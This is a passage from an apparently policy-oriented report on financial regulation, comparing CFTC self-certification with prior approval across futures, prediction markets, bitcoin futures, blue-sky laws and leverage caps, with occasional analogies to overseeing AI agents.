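Part 40 of the CFTC's regulations sets out the current procedure, and Appendix C to Part 38 gives the main guidance on designing a contract. According to the CFTC's *Self-Certification Filing Procedures*, an exchange must submit the contract's rules, a certification that the contract complies with the law, and a concise explanation of why it complies, with supporting documents or citations to data. It must also post a notice on its website. In an example from the latest general revision of these rules (CFTC 2024), the CFTC receives a filing before 8:15 a.m. on one business day, and trading can start at 8:15 a.m. on the next.

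The main legal test is that the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". A separate requirement covers position limits, or a looser system in which large traders must account for their positions. The CFTC illustrates both with a copper contract. The exchange should specify a grade that the industry already uses, estimate how much copper of that grade is available at its approved warehouses, and explain how it used the estimate to set a position limit. If the contract works, its price should match the price of physical copper on the day it expires.

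Under Appendix C, an exchange listing a cash-settled contract should consider how large and active the underlying market is, and whether the price series used for settlement is reliable, timely, publicly available and acceptable to the trade. Under the guidance, a contract is vulnerable if its settlement price comes from very few transactions or survey participants. Traders may also have an incentive to influence the data.

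These are much the same questions the CFTC put to applicants in 1999, but the exchange now answers them for itself first. The CFTC reported that numerous filings contained only cursory analysis, with particular gaps on new commodities such as rare earth metals. When it asked for more information, exchanges often sent it late, which suggested to the agency that some had certified their contracts before doing the analysis.

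The CFTC therefore amended the rule in 2024 to require an explanation that is "complete" as well as concise. The crypto company Coinbase objected that the CFTC had not shown that exchanges were certifying unlawful contracts. It also argued that the change would leave little difference between a certification and an application for approval. The CFTC replied that it was only clarifying an existing duty. It said the two processes differ because the exchange vouches for a contract it certifies, whereas the agency itself must decide whether a contract submitted for approval would break the law.

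An exchange can still ask for that decision. It may apply before, at the same time as or after certifying a contract, and a certified contract can trade while the CFTC considers the application. The CFTC must approve the contract unless it finds that the contract would violate the statute or the regulations.

Regulation 40.2(c) also lets the CFTC stay, or temporarily stop, the listing of a certified contract, but only while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or during proceedings to alter the contract's terms. It can't issue a stay just to get more time to read the filing. The commissioners can't delegate the decision to staff. Since the CFTC may have only one business day's notice, a stay would usually interrupt trading that had already begun.

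### The exchange as first reviewer

The CFTC expects exchanges to take primary responsibility for whether their contracts comply, at listing and for as long as the contracts trade. It relies on market surveillance, reviews and enforcement to catch problems the exchanges miss.

Exchanges are well placed for this job because they write the terms, talk to commercial users and see the trading as it happens. Shavell's theory supports leaving decisions to whoever knows most about the risk, which here is often the exchange.

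But the exchange, as the first reviewer, has a financial reason to approve a new contract, because it earns fees when people trade it. The exchanges argued in 1999 that they also had reason to be cautious, because traders would leave a market that was easy to manipulate. This argument is plausible for a large exchange whose customers are professionals who trade there daily. It is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a farmer whose local buyer sets prices from a distorted futures price. An exchange racing a rival to launch a new product also has a reason to cut its review short.

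To counter this conflict, the law requires the exchange to make a legal claim in its own name and publish its reasoning, so that rivals, traders and the CFTC can check it. Whether this is enough depends on how often the exchanges' certifications have turned out badly.

### Special review of event contracts

An event contract pays out depending on whether something happens, such as a hurricane causing more than a certain amount of damage. Exchanges that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets. Like any other exchange, they can self-certify new contracts, but contracts on some subjects face an extra test.

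The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US futures law, lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, and the CFTC finds it contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule went further and barred exchanges from listing any contract in these categories, as Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. It also let the CFTC review a contract that an exchange had listed anyway. In 2012, for example, the CFTC prohibited contracts on US federal elections at the North American Derivatives Exchange after finding that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest.

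The 2011 rule didn't define its categories, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill (2026). An exchange had to decide for itself whether a contract on a football match counted as gaming, and it made money if it decided that the contract didn't. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which proposed a replacement for the rule, reports that trading on prediction markets had passed $25 billion a year by 2025.

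The CFTC approved the final version on December 4, 2026, and it takes effect 60 days after official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the timetable for a review:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The review begins |
| Day 15 | The exchange receives the CFTC's concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
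| Day 60 | A senior CFTC official may recommend a decision |
| Day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| Day 90 | The commissioners may issue a final order |

The exchange can request or agree to an extension. If the commissioners issue no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the market. The new rule does not automatically ban everything in the five categories, but the CFTC expects to prohibit the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

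When the CFTC judges whether a contract is contrary to the public interest, it will weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against dangers such as manipulation and the misuse of confidential information. This revives part of the old economic purpose test, but only for a few kinds of contract, and the agency can rule against a contract after people have begun trading it, as KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) noted of the proposal.

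## Listing records: what followed when prior approval ended

Exchanges launched more contracts once they no longer needed the CFTC's approval, but the increase was modest for many years. The agency has stopped very few of the new contracts. That could mean exchanges mostly certify sound contracts, or that the CFTC has lacked the power or will to act against bad ones.

### Contracts before and after 2000

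The CFTC approved about 50 contracts a year between April 1997 and mid-1999. A CFTC list of the contracts that exchanges certified has roughly 130 entries for 2003 and about as many for the first nine months of 2004.

The real increase was probably smaller, because the list has separate entries for a future and the option on it. The CFTC product database also lists them separately, and it shows at least 51 approvals between late March and late October 1999. Based on that count, exchanges certified contracts about one and a half times as fast in 2003 as the CFTC had approved them in 1999, and about twice as fast in 2004.

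Many of the new entries were slight variations of the same contract. On September 30, 2004, the New York Mercantile Exchange certified 16 fuel contracts that differed mainly in the type of fuel and the region. On a single day in 2003, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange certified dozens of contracts on temperatures in Amsterdam, Berlin, London, Paris and Stockholm. But exchanges had also launched contracts in batches under prior approval. On August 12, 1999, the CFTC approved 20 futures and options on temperatures in ten American cities.

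The wait to list a new contract became much shorter. Fast-track approval had taken at least ten days. The CBOE Futures Exchange certified futures on the Volatility Index, a measure of expected swings in US share prices, on March 25, 2004 and listed them the next day. Exchanges didn't always list contracts that quickly, though. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange certified a future on consumer prices in November 2003 and listed it the following February.

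The subject matter wasn't entirely new either. The CFTC had approved a consumer price future in 1985 and contracts on catastrophe insurance and barge freight rates in 1992. In its June 2026 proposal on prediction markets, the CFTC wrote that nobody had ever used the economic purpose test to prohibit a futures contract. Exchanges may still have dropped ideas they expected to fail the test. The CFTC's statement also doesn't cover contracts that it rejected or changed because they were easy to manipulate.

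An advisory committee had told the CFTC in 1976 that the test was unnecessary. It argued that an actively traded contract will usually help the economy, unless it has a flaw, and that a contract nobody wants will go untraded. This is a good argument against making exchanges prove that a contract is useful, but it doesn't address flawed contracts that become popular.

The staff remarks column in the list of certified contracts shows no stays for 2003 or the first nine months of 2004, but it does show three withdrawals. In November 2002 the Chicago Board of Trade certified small versions of its wheat, corn and soybean futures. It later withdrew the certifications, asked for the CFTC's approval instead and listed the contracts in April 2003.

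Contracts that never traded are harder to count. About 50 of the entries for 2004 have no listing date, but 22 of those belong to HedgeStreet, an exchange that the CFTC had licensed only that February. HedgeStreet had certified contracts including options on prescription drugs, hospital services and house prices in six cities, and it may have launched some of them after the CFTC compiled the list. A contract with a listing date may still have attracted no traders.

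In 2010 the exchange Media Derivatives chose to ask the CFTC to approve a future and an option on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. The law no longer required the CFTC to check whether contracts could help anyone manage risk, but it did so because film studios had raised concerns, and it concluded that these could. The exchange's rules also barred studio employees who compiled box-office figures from trading. The CFTC approved the contracts in June, but they never traded. A month after the approval, Congress banned all futures on box-office receipts.

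### Bitcoin futures

On December 1, 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the CBOE Futures Exchange certified bitcoin futures. Trading began on December 10 at CBOE and a week later at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. By then bitcoin was close to $20,000, up from about $1,000 at the start of the year.

The main complaint came from the firms that would have to cover other people's losses. Every futures exchange uses a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and pays the winner if the loser can't. Each trader puts up a deposit, called margin. If a trader defaults and the margin doesn't cover the loss, the clearing house can draw on a fund that its members, mostly banks and brokers, pay into.

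The Futures Industry Association, which represents many of those members, sent the CFTC's chairman an open letter a few days before trading began. The association argued that one-day certification was unsuitable for such a novel and volatile product. A slower process would have let clearing members publicly discuss margin levels, trading limits, stress tests and whether bitcoin needed a separate guarantee fund. The members would bear much of the risk of a product that earned fees for the exchanges.

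The CFTC responded in January 2018 with a background paper on virtual currency futures. The agency said that the law gave it few grounds for blocking a certified contract, but that its staff had carried out a "heightened review" in the weeks before the launch. The exchanges had agreed to share information with the platforms where people traded bitcoin itself, and to set the threshold for reporting a trader's position at five bitcoins or lower. They had also raised margins to 47% of a contract's value at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and 44% at CBOE, both more than ten times the margin on corn futures.

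In May 2018 CFTC staff turned this approach into written guidance for later virtual currency contracts. They asked exchanges to consult clearing members and other interested parties before listing a contract, and to describe any opposing views in their filings. Staff withdrew the guidance in March 2025, citing their greater experience and the growth of the market.

Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value in the year after the launch, but the clearing failure that the association had feared did not happen. CBOE stopped adding new bitcoin futures in 2019, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's contract became well established. This supports letting the product launch. It is weaker evidence for self-certification, because the exchanges had set their unusually high margins after discussions with the regulator. Those discussions were in practice a prior review, although it relied on the exchanges'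 cooperation and excluded the public.

The review also dealt with the size of possible losses without anyone having to predict bitcoin's price. A payment company could similarly ask the provider of a new kind of agent for a large deposit at first, then reduce it as evidence came in.

### Event contracts

Exchanges made little use of their freedom to certify event contracts for most of the period since 2000. They listed an average of five new ones a year from 2006 to 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The number rose to 131 in 2021, stayed near that level for several years and then reached about 1,600 in 2025.

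Self-certification can't explain this growth by itself, because exchanges had been able to use it throughout. Demand grew, and the CFTC also became less willing to intervene. It had opened four reviews of event contracts under its special powers:

| Contracts | The CFTC's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election results, 2012 | Prohibited the contracts | The ban stood |
| American football games, 2020 | Began a review | The exchange withdrew the contracts a day before the deadline |
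| Control of Congress, 2023 | Prohibited the contracts | A court overturned the ban in 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 |
| Sports championships and victory celebrations, 2025 | Began a review and asked the exchange to suspend trading | The exchange refused, and the CFTC did not ban the contracts |

The football contracts were designed more cautiously than the other sports product, because their exchange, ErisX, planned to admit only traders with a commercial connection to the games, such as licensed bookmakers who had taken too many bets on one side. The exchange in the 2025 case ignored the request to suspend trading and faced no ban. By December 2025, trading in sports contracts had reached about $6 billion a month across 1.55 million customer accounts, according to CFTC figures cited in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

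The third case shows the opposite risk, that a regulator will block a product it has no right to block. The CFTC stopped Kalshi, an exchange, from listing election contracts, arguing that betting on an election was gaming and that many states prohibited such betting. The court ruled that the law concerns the event underlying a contract, not the act of trading it, and that an election is neither a game nor a crime. It didn't decide whether the contracts were good for the public. Kalshi lost about a year of trading because of the CFTC's mistake.

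The CFTC has also changed its view of what it should judge. In 2012 and 2023 it asked whether the election contracts were useful for hedging, drawing on the old economic purpose test. In 2024 it proposed to ban every contract in the special categories and to treat elections as gaming. In February 2026, under a new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that proposal, which he called a "frolic into merit regulation" (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal And Staff Sports Event Contracts Advisory*, 2026). Merit regulation, or merit review, means judging whether a product is good enough or fair, and not only whether the seller describes it honestly. In June, the CFTC also said its 2012 order had been wrong to bring back the economic purpose test.

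### The rules of 2026

The CFTC spent much of 2026 writing rules for prediction markets, which already had more than a million customers. In February it published insider trading cases from these markets. In March its staff issued an advisory to exchanges, and the commissioners invited comments on possible new rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), saw the two March documents as a sharp break with the previous leadership's policies. The commissioners received about 3,500 comments, but only about 300 made detailed recommendations.

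In June the CFTC also moved to single filings that cover several contracts, which saves work when an exchange offers the same question about many cities or teams. In July it warned exchanges against certifications written from a template. A single explanation may be enough for a hundred similar contracts, but only if they are vulnerable to manipulation in the same way. Single filings also complicate the yearly counts, because one filing may now cover many contracts.

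In November, EconoTimes reported that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of proposed contracts. Kalshi said the agency had flagged some of its weather-related submissions. Self-certification depends on these notices because they are often the regulator's first chance to see what an exchange is about to offer.

Later that month the CFTC completed a rule on trading data for certain fully collateralised event contracts, in which traders pay in advance the most they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, these contracts come under the reporting system for futures, and exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Full payment in advance protects the other side of a trade from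 default, but it doesn't prevent insider trading, and investigators can't easily catch an insider if they don't know who placed the order. In Shavell's model, such a gap lowers the chance that a wrongdoer will have to pay. The CFTC is closing it about a year after the surge in listings.

On December 3 the CFTC proposed limits on how prediction markets recruit customers. According to Gayed, the practices the agency wants to restrict include undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, odds displayed in a bookmaker's format and funding by credit card.

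The next day it approved the final rule on contracts that may be contrary to the public interest. The rule adopts the court's approach and applies the special review only to contracts whose settlement depends on something that happens within one of the listed activities. Sports now count as gaming, which makes sports contracts eligible for review but doesn't ban them.

The June proposal had covered sports in more detail. It favoured contracts on the outcome of a game, particularly in sports with a governing body that polices cheating. It opposed contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, single plays and games below college level. A single player or referee can determine many of those outcomes, so they are easier to rig than the result of a match. This distinction comes from the old practice of checking a contract's design, and an exchange could apply it before listing a contract.

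Trading can continue during a review, so the CFTC acknowledged in June that people would probably trade some contracts that it later prohibited. It can ask an exchange to suspend trading, but no statute obliges the exchange to agree. If the CFTC then prohibits the contract, traders' positions are closed out. The agency hopes to need few reviews, because exchanges can now read the criteria before they file. It would struggle to hold many, since reviewing even one in ten of the 1,600 new contracts a year would mean opening about three cases a week.

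### The derivatives that Congress exempted in 2000

The law that made self-certification generally available also dealt with swaps, and critics blame that part for far greater harm. A swap is a privately negotiated contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. US law required futures to trade on a regulated exchange, and during the 1990s it was unclear how far this applied to swaps. In 1999 a group of senior federal regulators recommended exempting most swaps between large institutions, and Congress did so the following year.

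A credit default swap pays the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt. The insurance group AIG, an extreme case of a judgment-proof firm, sold large numbers of these swaps on securities backed by American mortgages without setting aside enough money to cover them. When the housing market collapsed in 2008, AIG could not pay, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to stop its failure from spreading.

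Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. In its 2011 report, six of the ten members called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps encouraged risky mortgage lending by appearing to protect investors, and let investors place additional bets on the same mortgages. Regulators could not see how these contracts tied large firms together.

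The other four members dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought that blaming weak regulation was too simple, because countries with different rules had suffered housing bubbles and bank failures too. Peter Wallison blamed US housing policy. He wrote that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps, and that it appeared to be an outlier.

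The dissenters make a good case that the exemption did not cause the whole crisis. Its role in AIG's collapse is harder to dismiss, since a requirement to post margin would have limited how much AIG could sell. But a margin requirement is different from prior approval. Congress left large institutions free to trade most swaps without a regulated exchange, a central clearing house or routine reports to the CFTC, rather than replacing a review of each swap with self-certification.

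The pre-2000 approval test probably would not have stopped the trade either. The CFTC argued in June 2026 that, given how many kinds of futures it had approved, the test would probably not have led it to prohibit the derivatives that politicians later blamed for the crisis. The CFTC had an interest in playing down the old test, because it was explaining why it would not bring the test back. Still, credit default swaps have an obvious use for hedging, and the danger came from how many of them one firm sold and how little it held in reserve.

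When Congress revisited the subject in 2010, it moved a large part of the swap market onto regulated platforms, required central clearing and reporting, and gave the CFTC its special powers over event contracts. But it kept self-certification for futures.

### Commodity funds at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a similar change much more recently for exchange-traded products, which are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange and follow the price of an asset such as gold. Before then, to list most funds that held a commodity directly, an exchange needed the SEC to approve a rule change specific to that fund, which could take up to 240 days.

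On September 17, 2025, the SEC approved generic listing standards for Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX. A fund that meets them can list without a rule of its own, and press reports put the new maximum wait at about 75 days. A commodity can qualify in three ways:

- it trades on a market that belongs to an international group for sharing surveillance data
- a futures contract on it has traded for at least six months on an exchange that the CFTC regulates, and the stock exchange can obtain surveillance data from that market
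- an existing exchange-traded fund already has at least 40% of its assets exposed to it.

The first application for a US fund holding bitcoin was filed in 2013, but the SEC did not approve one until January 2024, after losing a court case. Funds holding ether followed that July. Within two months of the new standards, exchanges had listed funds for the cryptocurrencies solana, litecoin, hedera and XRP.

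Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner who opposed the change, objected that the agency was avoiding its duty to examine unproven products before they reached investors. The standards do keep one kind of prior check, since a commodity usually needs a track record in a supervised market. But the second route can begin with a futures contract that an exchange has self-certified. After six months of trading, that contract can make a fund for ordinary investors possible even if neither regulator has looked at it closely, so the waiting period is useful only if someone studies the trading during it.

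### What the counts leave out

Prior approval ended as trading was moving from floors to screens, which made it much cheaper to launch a contract and keep it open with few customers. In 2002, for example, the New York Mercantile Exchange launched small crude oil and natural gas futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system. Exchanges would probably have listed more contracts even if they had still needed approval. Later, phone apps brought event contracts to a mass market at about the time the CFTC became more permissive. It is therefore not possible to tell from the yearly totals how much of the increase came from looser regulation and how much from new technology.

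Listing records also show how many products were listed, not how much harm they caused. One badly designed contract can do more damage than a thousand that nobody trades. Price data are a better measure of that harm, and economists have used them to study outright bans.

The benefits and losses from prior approval are both hard to see. A list of approvals does not show the harm avoided when an exchange drops a dangerous contract because it expects a refusal, or quietly corrects the terms after a call from CFTC staff. It also omits the loss when a useful contract never reaches the market. The official entry for ErisX's football contracts records only that the exchange withdrew them. The public knows that staff had drafted an order to prohibit them because a commissioner mentioned it afterwards.

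## Statistical studies of prior approval and product limits in finance

Comparing similar places under different rules can sometimes show effects that a list of approvals leaves out. Economists often use a method called difference in differences, in which they measure how an outcome changed in places that adopted a rule and subtract the change over the same period in places that didn't. The result reflects the rule only if both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, so careful researchers check whether they did before the rule was adopted.

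### Merit review of shares

In 1911 Kansas began to require most companies to get permission from the state's bank commissioner before selling shares or bonds to the public. He could give it only if he judged that the investment "promises a fair return". This was pure merit review, because he could refuse even a company that had told the truth about itself. Twenty-four other states passed broadly similar "blue sky" laws by the end of 1913, and every state except Nevada had one by the early 1930s.

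The Kansas commissioner, J.N. Dolley, gave permission to 49 of the 111 companies that applied between March 1911 and April 1913, according to records cited by Mahoney and Mei (2025) in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*. Dolley, a small-town banker, had campaigned for the law after concluding that people were withdrawing their savings to buy securities.

Banks elsewhere had the same interest. *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (Mahoney, 2003) analysed when and why 47 states passed these laws. The strength of progressive lobbies strongly influenced whether a state adopted one, but the number of small banks had more influence on which type it chose. Stricter laws raised small banks' profits, so some refusals may have protected banks from competition rather than investors from fraud.

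Mahoney and Mei asked whether the laws made it harder for ordinary companies to raise money. No state-level figures on share sales exist for the period, so they used the total capital of each state's manufacturers, which the census recorded every five years from 1899 to 1919. They compared 30 states that adopted a law before 1919 with 18 that adopted one later or not at all. They estimate that the laws left manufacturing capital about 24% lower than it would otherwise have been. Business failures rose by 2.6 a year per 1,000 firms, compared with an average of 9 in 1909. Among states that adopted a law after 1917, residents' dividend income fell by about a fifth.

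The main reason to doubt the 24% estimate is that the adopting states may already have been falling behind. Even after Mahoney and Mei adjust for differences in railways, school spending and coal production, their estimates imply that manufacturing capital in the early adopters fell 18% further behind between 1899 and 1904, and another 14% by 1909, before any state had such a law. It fell 16% further behind in the next five years. The estimates for the years before the laws are imprecise, and a statistical test can't rule out noise. But they are also consistent with the laws having been most popular in states where industry was growing slowly.

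The evidence from Kansas is better. Mahoney and Mei built a "synthetic Kansas", a weighted average of Indiana, Minnesota, Mississippi and Nevada whose manufacturing capital per person had closely followed that of the real Kansas since 1880. By 1914, manufacturing capital per person was 16% lower in the real Kansas than in the synthetic one. They did the same for 21 states that had no such law yet, and none diverged as sharply from its synthetic version, relative to how closely the two had matched before. However, the result comes from a single state with an unusually zealous commissioner.

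Agrawal (2013), in *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance*, also used the different dates on which states passed these laws, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After their state passed a law, companies paid higher dividends, issued more shares and grew, and their operating performance and market value improved.

Both results could be right, because Agrawal studied companies whose shares already traded publicly. These companies could win a commissioner's approval more easily, and they could also sell shares through brokers in New York, where the law didn't require advance approval. Investors may have trusted them more once the state was screening out frauds. A small, unknown company had to persuade its local commissioner, and if it failed, it never appeared in stock-market data. A review of agents' tools might similarly help large developers by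 making users trust their products more, while shutting out a lone programmer with a good tool but no reputation.

Neither study measured how much the laws reduced investors' losses to fraud, which was the laws' stated purpose. Mahoney and Mei can therefore show at most that the laws slowed investment, and some of the investment that didn't happen may have been in worthless companies.

When Congress began regulating share offerings in 1933, it rejected merit review, in which an official decides which investments are good, and instead required companies to publish information for investors. Most state laws have since moved toward disclosure too, and now cover only offerings too small to need federal registration. Mahoney and Mei report that Brüggemann and colleagues (2018), who studied 2001 to 2010, found that small companies' shares were easier to trade in states with stricter laws. Because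 modern state laws rely heavily on disclosure, this finding provides little evidence about the effect of merit review.

Some states kept merit review for much longer, and Massachusetts made the best-known mistake. In December 1980 it barred Apple Computer from selling shares to residents in its initial public offering because regulators considered the shares too risky. Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The case shows how much a single refusal can cost investors, but it doesn't show how often reviewers are wrong, because people remember only the refusals of companies that later succeeded. A rule against expensive shares in young companies would have excluded Apple, but also many companies that went on to fail.

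### Approval of insurance prices

American states also differ in when they review insurance rates. Some require insurers to get rates approved before using them, while others let insurers use new rates immediately and review them later. At first sight this closely parallels the choice for AI agents, since the same companies sell the same product under both systems.

The regulator, though, mainly judges whether a price is excessive, unfair or too low to cover future claims, not whether the product is dangerous. Comparing average prices can also mislead. If a state holds premiums down, insurers may leave or turn away risky drivers, so the average price can be low even when some people struggle to get insurance at all.

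Until 2008, Massachusetts set car insurance rates for all companies. That year it began letting each company file its own rates, which the insurance commissioner could still reject. National insurers that had stayed away, such as Progressive and Geico, then began selling there. Their arrival suggests that the old system discouraged competition, but it is poor evidence against prior approval, because the reform moved the state from setting rates towards reviewing the rates that companies proposed.

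### Banning a futures contract

In 1958 Congress banned futures on onions, the first time the United States had outlawed futures trading in any commodity. A Senate committee blamed speculators for "severe and unwarranted fluctuations" in the price of onions. If the committee was right, prices should have become steadier after the ban.

The US Department of Agriculture's *Effects of Futures Trading on Price Performance in the Cash Onion Market* (1973) tested whether futures trading affected onion prices. Onions suited the test because they had little or no futures trading before the Second World War, an active market after it and none after the ban on onion futures. The study compared weekly and monthly prices from 1930 to 1968, excluding the war years and concentrating on Michigan and Chicago. Prices behaved much the same in the nine crop years after the ban as they had when futures were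 trading.

Prices seemed steadier after the war than before it, but much of that difference comes from one unusual crop year, 1931, so it may not show that the futures market helped. Jesse (1973), also writing for the USDA, likewise found no difference between the periods before, during and after futures trading.

Jacks, in *Populists v. Theorists*, reached a different conclusion using monthly Chicago onion prices from 1953 to 1963. Prices changed by an average of about 16% from one month to the next in the last year of futures trading, and 25% in the first year without it. But between the five years before the ban and the five years after, the average change rose only from 19% to 20%. The spread of prices relative to their average level fell between the same two periods, which Jacks attributes mainly to a large rise in the average price. Jacks considers the evidence as a whole favourable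 to futures markets.

The USDA's finding of no clear effect looks safer, because one bad harvest can dominate a comparison of single years. Traders had also faced limits on the size of their positions since September 1956, according to the Commodity Exchange Authority's *Futures Trading in Onions*. These limits had been in force for only about two years when Congress banned the market, but they meant it was already more restricted than the market that had caused the complaints.

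Jacks also looked at 16 futures markets that opened between the 1860s and the 1980s, trading goods from wheat and cotton to live pigs. In 13 of them, average monthly price changes were smaller in the five years after the market opened than in the five years before. Seasonal price swings shrank in all 16. But the years with futures trading always came later, so better transport, storage or communications could also have steadied prices. Wars and depressions affected some of the markets too.

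Germany unintentionally created a cleaner test when it banned grain futures in Berlin from January 1897 and allowed them again in April 1900. Jacks could observe prices when the market closed and when it reopened, and compare them with prices abroad. The table shows the variability of daily wheat prices, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price, divided by its mean and multiplied by 1,000.

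| City | 1896, Berlin futures allowed | 1897, banned | April 1899 to March 1900, banned | April 1900 to March 1901, allowed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 12.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Liverpool | 23.1 | 22.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| New York | 23.9 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 10.4 |

When the ban began, prices became very slightly less stable in Berlin and more stable in the other two cities. When it ended, price variability fell by more than a quarter in Berlin and rose elsewhere. The one-year windows avoid most of the disruption that the Spanish-American War of 1898 caused in grain markets.

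Besides banning futures, however, the German law prohibited the publication of certain prices and put representatives of farmers and millers on the exchange's executive committees. Some of the instability could have come from the loss of public price information.

More recently, Chari and Christiano (2019), in *Financialization in Commodity Markets*, also examined whether speculation destabilises prices. They compared many commodities with and without futures markets and found no support for the view that more futures trading raises the level or volatility of prices.

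These results are evidence against banning a product merely because people use it to speculate, but they provide much less evidence about manipulation. A study of average volatility might not detect a market corner that happened once in ten years, even though it could ruin the people on the losing side. Before 2000, CFTC reviewers mostly looked for contract terms that would make this kind of manipulation possible, and none of these studies tests whether they were good at finding them.

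### Capping the size of bets

A regulator can also leave a product on the market and limit how much anyone can lose with it. In October 2010 the CFTC did this for small investors who bet on exchange rates. Their brokers offered leverage, which lets a customer take a position larger than their own money would buy. Someone who puts up €20,000 to take a €100,000 position has leverage of 5:1 and loses the full €20,000 if the price moves 20% the wrong way. At 100:1, a 1% move is enough to lose the whole deposit.

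The CFTC capped leverage at 50:1 for major currencies and 20:1 for others, while brokers in Europe remained free to offer more. In *Should retail investors' leverage be limited?*, Heimer and Simsek (2017) used this difference to study whether the American cap helped traders or merely made trading harder. Their data covered 1,193 traders in the United States and 1,479 in Europe from May 2010 to April 2011. It came from a social network for currency traders that copied members' transactions directly from their brokers, so members couldn't hide their losses.

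The cap reduced the average American trader's volume by 23% relative to the Europeans. It also reduced losses, mostly among the traders who took the biggest risks. Before the cap, the fifth of Americans who used the most leverage lost an average of 44% a month, while the fifth who used the least lost 3%. That gap of 41 percentage points narrowed to 18 after the cap. The gap in Europe narrowed by about 6 points over the same months, so Heimer and Simsek credit the cap with an improvement of about 18 points after rounding, or about 40% of what the high-leverage traders had been losing.

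The traders lost less mainly because they paid less to their brokers, not because they had become much better at predicting exchange rates. Brokers earn the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell. That cost grows with the size of the position, so a customer with 100:1 leverage pays it on a hundred times their own money. Using a low estimate of brokers' charges, Heimer and Simsek attribute about 60% of the high-leverage traders' earlier losses to trading costs.

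The brokers bore much of the cost of the rule. Their capital above the legal minimum fell by about 25% relative to similar firms that didn't serve these customers. Only four of the roughly 25 brokers that served them at the time survived until the study. The brokers didn't pass the cost on to traders through worse prices, since the gap between their prices and wholesale prices didn't change significantly.

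The study has several limitations:

- The law also made brokers register with the CFTC, so the cap wasn't the only change. The fact that heavy users of leverage changed the most does suggest that the cap mattered.
- Half the traders had no more than four months of records, partly because people who lose their money stop trading.
- The averages give a small account the same weight as a large one. When Heimer and Simsek weighted accounts by size, a few big traders dominated and the results became too erratic to use. The total amount of money lost may therefore not have fallen by 40%.

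In January 2010, nine months before the cap, the CFTC announced that it wanted to protect customers by limiting leverage to 10:1. Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year high that week, but the announcement had no significant effect on how much people traded or lost. An announcement in an official journal isn't the same as a clear warning on the screen before each trade, but many people evidently heard that the regulator considered leverage dangerous and kept using it.

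A spending limit on a payment agent is like a leverage cap in that whoever sets it doesn't need to predict which customers will make bad decisions. The currency study can't show whether such limits would prevent a sudden fall in a market, because the people it covered traded far too little as a group to move exchange rates.

In 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) banned the sale to ordinary investors of binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing depending on a price at a set time. It let firms keep selling contracts for difference, which pay the change in an asset's price, but capped leverage at levels ranging from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. National regulators had found that between 74% and 89% of ordinary customers lost money on these contracts.

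ESMA's measures are harder to evaluate than the American cap. They also protected customers from losing more than they had in their accounts, stopped firms from offering bonuses and required each firm to publish the share of its customers who lost money. They all took effect within about a month and applied throughout the European Union, so there was no obvious comparison group of unaffected European customers. Cryptocurrency prices were also falling sharply that year, which could have reduced trading by itself.

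### Supervised trials

Regulatory sandboxes have produced some data, mostly on how well the participating firms did. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority admits groups of start-ups to its sandbox twice a year. Each firm must offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and show that it needs the regulator's help. It then has six months to test its product, with a case officer to guide it through the rules.

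In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied whether entering a regulatory sandbox helped firms raise money. The sandbox admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The researchers compared firms that had already entered with those that would enter later, reasoning that both had met the same standard. Firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 more, in the two years after entry. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same figure.

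Most of the gain came within six months, which suggests that investors treated admission as a sign of quality rather than waiting for the test results. Smaller and younger firms gained the most, as did firms whose chief executives had no background in financial law. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

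The main threat to these findings is selection, because the regulator chose the firms and may have picked ones that were about to do well anyway. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate this selection from the effect of the sandbox itself. They matched each sandbox firm with another start-up from the same industry and founding year, and also compared the sandbox firms before and after they entered.

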